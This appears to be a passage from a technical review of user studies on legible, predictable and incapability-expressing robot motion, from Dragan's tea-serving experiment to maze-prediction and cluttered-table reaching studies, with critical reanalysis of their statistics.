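Miura and Zilberstein scored their 2021 policies with the same simulated observer that the planner had used to find them. They did this again in their 2024 paper on messages, leaving tests with people for future work. Such a score measures how well the search worked, but it can't reveal a wrong assumption about the observer, because the score depends on the same assumption.

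Tests with people can support three claims:

- *Model accuracy*: people draw the conclusions that the planner predicts.
- *Observer performance*: people understand or predict the robot faster or more accurately than they would with ordinary behaviour.
- *Task performance*: the person and the robot do their joint work better.

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. If a planner overestimates β, Detour will raise people's belief in A by less than predicted, but it may still be more informative than Direct. If Detour makes the robot arrive two seconds later and lets its partner start only one second earlier, the pair may finish later even though the partner understands sooner.

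Baker and colleagues' experiments with animated aliens tested model accuracy, but nobody had planned the aliens' paths to inform an onlooker.

### Reaching for one of two objects

In 2013, Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of reaching movements in scenes with two objects. The experiments tested how well observers performed, and found that legibility and predictability conflict for people as they do in the model. The results also gave some support to the cost-based formulas for the two properties, but not for the extreme movements that confused people in the experiments by Dragan and Srinivasa.

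Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein tested legibility in a setting closer to an OAMDP, where actions have uncertain effects. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) reports initial evidence that people interpret legible behaviour better.

### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether clearer motion helps people work with a robot. Eighteen participants filled tea orders beside a real two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for a coloured cup and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Participants could start collecting as soon as they could tell which cup the robot was reaching for, so the study tested both how well they inferred the robot's goal and how well the task went.

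Every participant worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything, but could twist and turn on the way. Predictable motion was efficient, and legible motion exaggerated the reach to one side to make it clear which cup was the target. All the reaches took the same amount of time.

Each round had four orders, and participants had to guess the cup only in the first and third. The cups stood far apart in the first order. In the third, which provided the main comparison, they stood close together and farther from the robot.

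In the third order, participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. In the first order, they did equally well with both motions, since an efficient reach already makes the target clear when the cups are far apart.

The evidence on task performance is less clear. The researchers measured the time until the participant put the last ingredient on the tray. Fifteen of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 27% of the time). In the video recordings, some participants who had recognised the cup early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which used up some of the time they had gained.

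This p-value may understate the evidence. If the two motions were equally good, there would be less than a 1% chance of 15 or more of the 18 people being faster with the legible one. The published statistics also appear to treat the data as coming from 54 separate people, rather than 18 people who each tried three motions, and a test that does this can miss a small but consistent gain. However, the robot took longer to do its part than the participants took to do theirs. Participants who finished sooner would probably have waited longer for the cup, so even a real time saving might not have completed the order any earlier.

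Functional motion was clearly the worst on both measures. But the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible, so this comparison shows how badly functional motion can perform, not how it typically performs.

Twelve participants preferred the legible motion overall. It tended to receive higher ratings than predictable motion for qualities such as fluency and trust, but the differences were not significant.

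Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the efficient one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Some said the efficient reach had gone towards the wrong cup at first, though it hadn't. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people had come to think they would have expected whichever motion was easiest to work with. In an online follow-up, 16 people thought about how the robot would move before comparing videos of the two motions. With no cup to guess, they chose the efficient motion as the better match about 70% of the time. Asking people afterwards whether a robot moved as expected may therefore be a poor test of model accuracy.

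Functional motion also led some people to think the robot was searching, choosing at random or trying to trick them. A planner that considered only the possible cups as explanations could not predict these reactions.

### From five objects to twenty

*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 40 people could tell which objects real Baxter robots were reaching for. One table had five objects side by side, and the other had 20 in a cluttered arrangement, closer to what a workshop or kitchen table usually holds. The arm stopped after each section of its movement, and participants ranked their five best guesses about its target.

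The study compared two legible planners. One followed a 2018 method that had done best in an earlier survey of ten legibility methods. It keeps the hand high until it is above the target and then drops down. The new planner treats the target as if it pulled on the hand and the other objects as if they pushed it away. The total force is

pull + ξ · push, with ξ = exp(−D),

where D measures how far the arrangement of the objects is from an even spread. ξ was 1.0 on the uncluttered table and 0.06 on the cluttered one.

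Participants did about equally well with both planners when there were five objects. With 20 objects, their guesses were much farther from the target for both planners, but significantly closer for the new planner than for the old one.

Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues attribute the new planner's advantage to the way it avoids other objects. But by their formula, each object on the cluttered table pushes the hand with only 6% of its full strength. The advantage may come partly from the planner's lower path, which could make it easier to see what the hand is approaching.

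Some of the drop in accuracy would occur even if the objects were well spaced, because a random guess is right one time in five with five objects and one time in 20 with 20. The study shows that legible planners can lose much of their effectiveness on a crowded table. It does not show whether they still do better than a planner that ignores the observer, because it did not include an ordinary, efficient reach for comparison.

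Many participants found sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother or straighter movements. Taylor and colleagues suspected a similar problem with turns in their restaurant study.

### Guessing a robot's next step

The October 2024 version of *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* compares the model's predictions with people's responses, so it tests the model's accuracy as well as the observers' performance. Twenty people watched a robot move through seven mazes, M1 to M7, and pressed an arrow key before each step to predict where it would go next. Their answers did not affect the robot's moves. The researchers excluded one person from the analysis of errors and response times because that person responded very slowly.

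Each participant saw three robots, identified by colour, and knew that the robots would behave differently. The *random* robot took a shortest path and chose at random whenever two steps were equally good. The *habitual* robot also took a shortest path, but it broke ties using one order of preference among directions throughout a maze, which often led it along a wall. The researchers drew one of four such orders for each maze. The *predictable* robot followed the policy that minimises the modelled observer's errors. The table gives the average number of wrong predictions per maze, first for the modelled observer and then for the participants.

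| Maze | Random: model, people | Habitual: model, people | Predictable: model, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2.9, 3.4 | 2.0, 1.1 | 1.5, 1.1 |
| M2 | 3.3, 3.9 | 2.1, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| M3 | 2.9, 2.9 | 2.1, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.7 |
| M4 | 3.1, 3.3 | 2.1, 0.9 | 2.0, 0.5 |
| M5 | 3.3, 3.1 | 2.5, 0.6 | 2.0, 1.4 |
| M6 | 10.5, 12.8 | 10.3, 10.1 | 2.7, 2.3 |
| M7 | 2.6, 2.7 | 2.8, 2.5 | 1.7, 1.8 |
| Sum | 28.6, 32.1 | 23.9, 17.2 | 13.9, 10.3 |

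(The paper's own totals for people are about 5% lower, apparently because they divide by 20 participants instead of 19.)

People made about a third as many prediction errors with the predictable robot as with the random one, and they took 0.34 seconds per step to answer instead of 0.50.

The predictable robot's advantage over the habitual robot comes entirely from M6, the largest maze. Over the other six mazes, people made 7.1 errors with the habitual robot and 8.0 with the predictable one. The researchers had designed M6, which has many small rooms, so that knowing the robot's habits would help little. The predictable robot also did better in M7, but it did worse in M3 and M5. In those two mazes, it had two equally predictable routes and could take either, while the habitual robot stuck to its habit.

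The model was fairly accurate for the random robot, but it predicted about 24 errors for the habitual one, and people made only 17. The model's observer never learns, so it keeps guessing at random between two equally good steps, while people quickly noticed which way the robot tended to go. The researchers suggest treating the habit as a hidden type that the observer can infer. In simple mazes, a designer may be able to make a robot nearly as easy to predict just by having it always settle ties the same way.

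People also expected the robot to keep going straight. They often made mistakes when the predictable robot turned, even where only one step was sensible under the model. After a surprise, they answered more slowly and were likely to get the next step wrong too, apparently because they had been thinking several steps ahead. The model treats each prediction as independent, so it doesn't account for these runs of errors. The researchers suggest capturing the preference for straight lines by including the robot's direction in the state and treating turns as separate actions.

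Participants often said that the predictable robot's opening choice surprised them, especially in M6. Even so, of the 19 who said which robot was easiest to anticipate, 11 chose the predictable one and seven chose the habitual one. The study didn't test task performance, because participants only made predictions.

### Showing what a robot can't do

An OAMDP agent can earn a reward for making the observer believe that the agent cannot do something. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) studied how a robot can show this with its body. They used five tasks that a simulated robot could not complete: lifting a cup that was too heavy, pushing a fixed shelf forwards, pushing it sideways, opening a locked cabinet and turning a locked door handle.

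In each task, the robot's hand is stuck, so the planner has the elbow, shoulder and base copy the movement that the hand would have made. When the cup is too heavy, for example, the hand stays on the cup while the elbow rises. The planner scores each of these body parts by

|v| · |w| · (cos α)³,

where v is the movement of the body part, w is the movement that the hand should have made, and α is the angle between them. A movement in exactly the right direction counts in full, while one of the same size that is 60° off counts only an eighth as much. The planner adds up these scores and also favours smooth motion.

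Copying a successful attempt more literally didn't always work. When the planner had the elbow and shoulder move as they would in a successful push, the robot swung to the left, which looked nothing like pushing.

The main study tested observer performance by showing videos online to 120 people. Each person saw one task. Half saw the planned motion, and half saw a robot that repeatedly moved back and retried the failing action. Based on two earlier studies of 60 people each, the researchers made the attempt in the planned motion faster than the return movement and showed it three times. The repeated-failure motion used the same speeds and number of repetitions.

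With the planned motion, 95% of participants ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% for repeated failures. Gains were largest for the two pushing tasks. The lifting task improved less because reaching for a cup already suggests an intention to lift it.

Participants also ranked five possible causes of the failure. The correct cause had an average rank of 1.98 with the planned motion and 3.02 with repeated failures. Random ranking would give an average of 3, so people learned almost nothing about the cause from repeated failures. The planned motion didn't distinguish every cause, since, as Kwon and colleagues point out, a cup that is too heavy looks much the same as a robot that is too weak.

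After seeing videos of both robots, participants said they were more willing to help the one with the planned motion and to work with it in future. Nobody helped either robot, so these answers aren't evidence of better task performance. The study also doesn't test the accuracy of a Bayesian observer model, because the planner maximises similarity to a successful action and never calculates what the observer believes. It covers only failures in which the hand can't move any further. A robot that can't recognise an object or grasp it would need another way to show the problem.

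### What people read into a robot's movement

People watching a robot may also form opinions about its competence or mood. In *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, a University of Washington dissertation, Walker (2025) studies how to influence these judgements without rewriting the robot's task. The idea is to adjust the visible parts of the robot's behaviour to fit a model of how people draw conclusions.

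Three of the experiments concern robots that explore to learn. Participants watched videos and rated how competent and curious the robots seemed. Walker found that people's impressions of the robots sometimes didn't match what the robots were doing. An observer who doesn't know that a robot is learning may misread its exploration.

Another part of the dissertation tests model accuracy more directly. Walker used people's responses to robot movements in a home to build a model of the qualities they attribute to the robot, then compared the model's predictions with people's judgements of new movements. User evaluations supported using this model to control the impression a robot gives. A designer can balance that impression against the robot's task with a single parameter, similar in purpose to λ in an OAMDP.

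The dissertation also includes a system that helps a person operate a robot remotely among densely packed objects. A comparison with a standard form of assistance supported a method that lets the designer trade some assistance for behaviour that the operator can understand more easily. The person controls the robot in this case, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a passive observer. Walker also warns that badly designed signals can be worse than none outside the laboratory, because a robot that distracts the people working beside it is a hazard.
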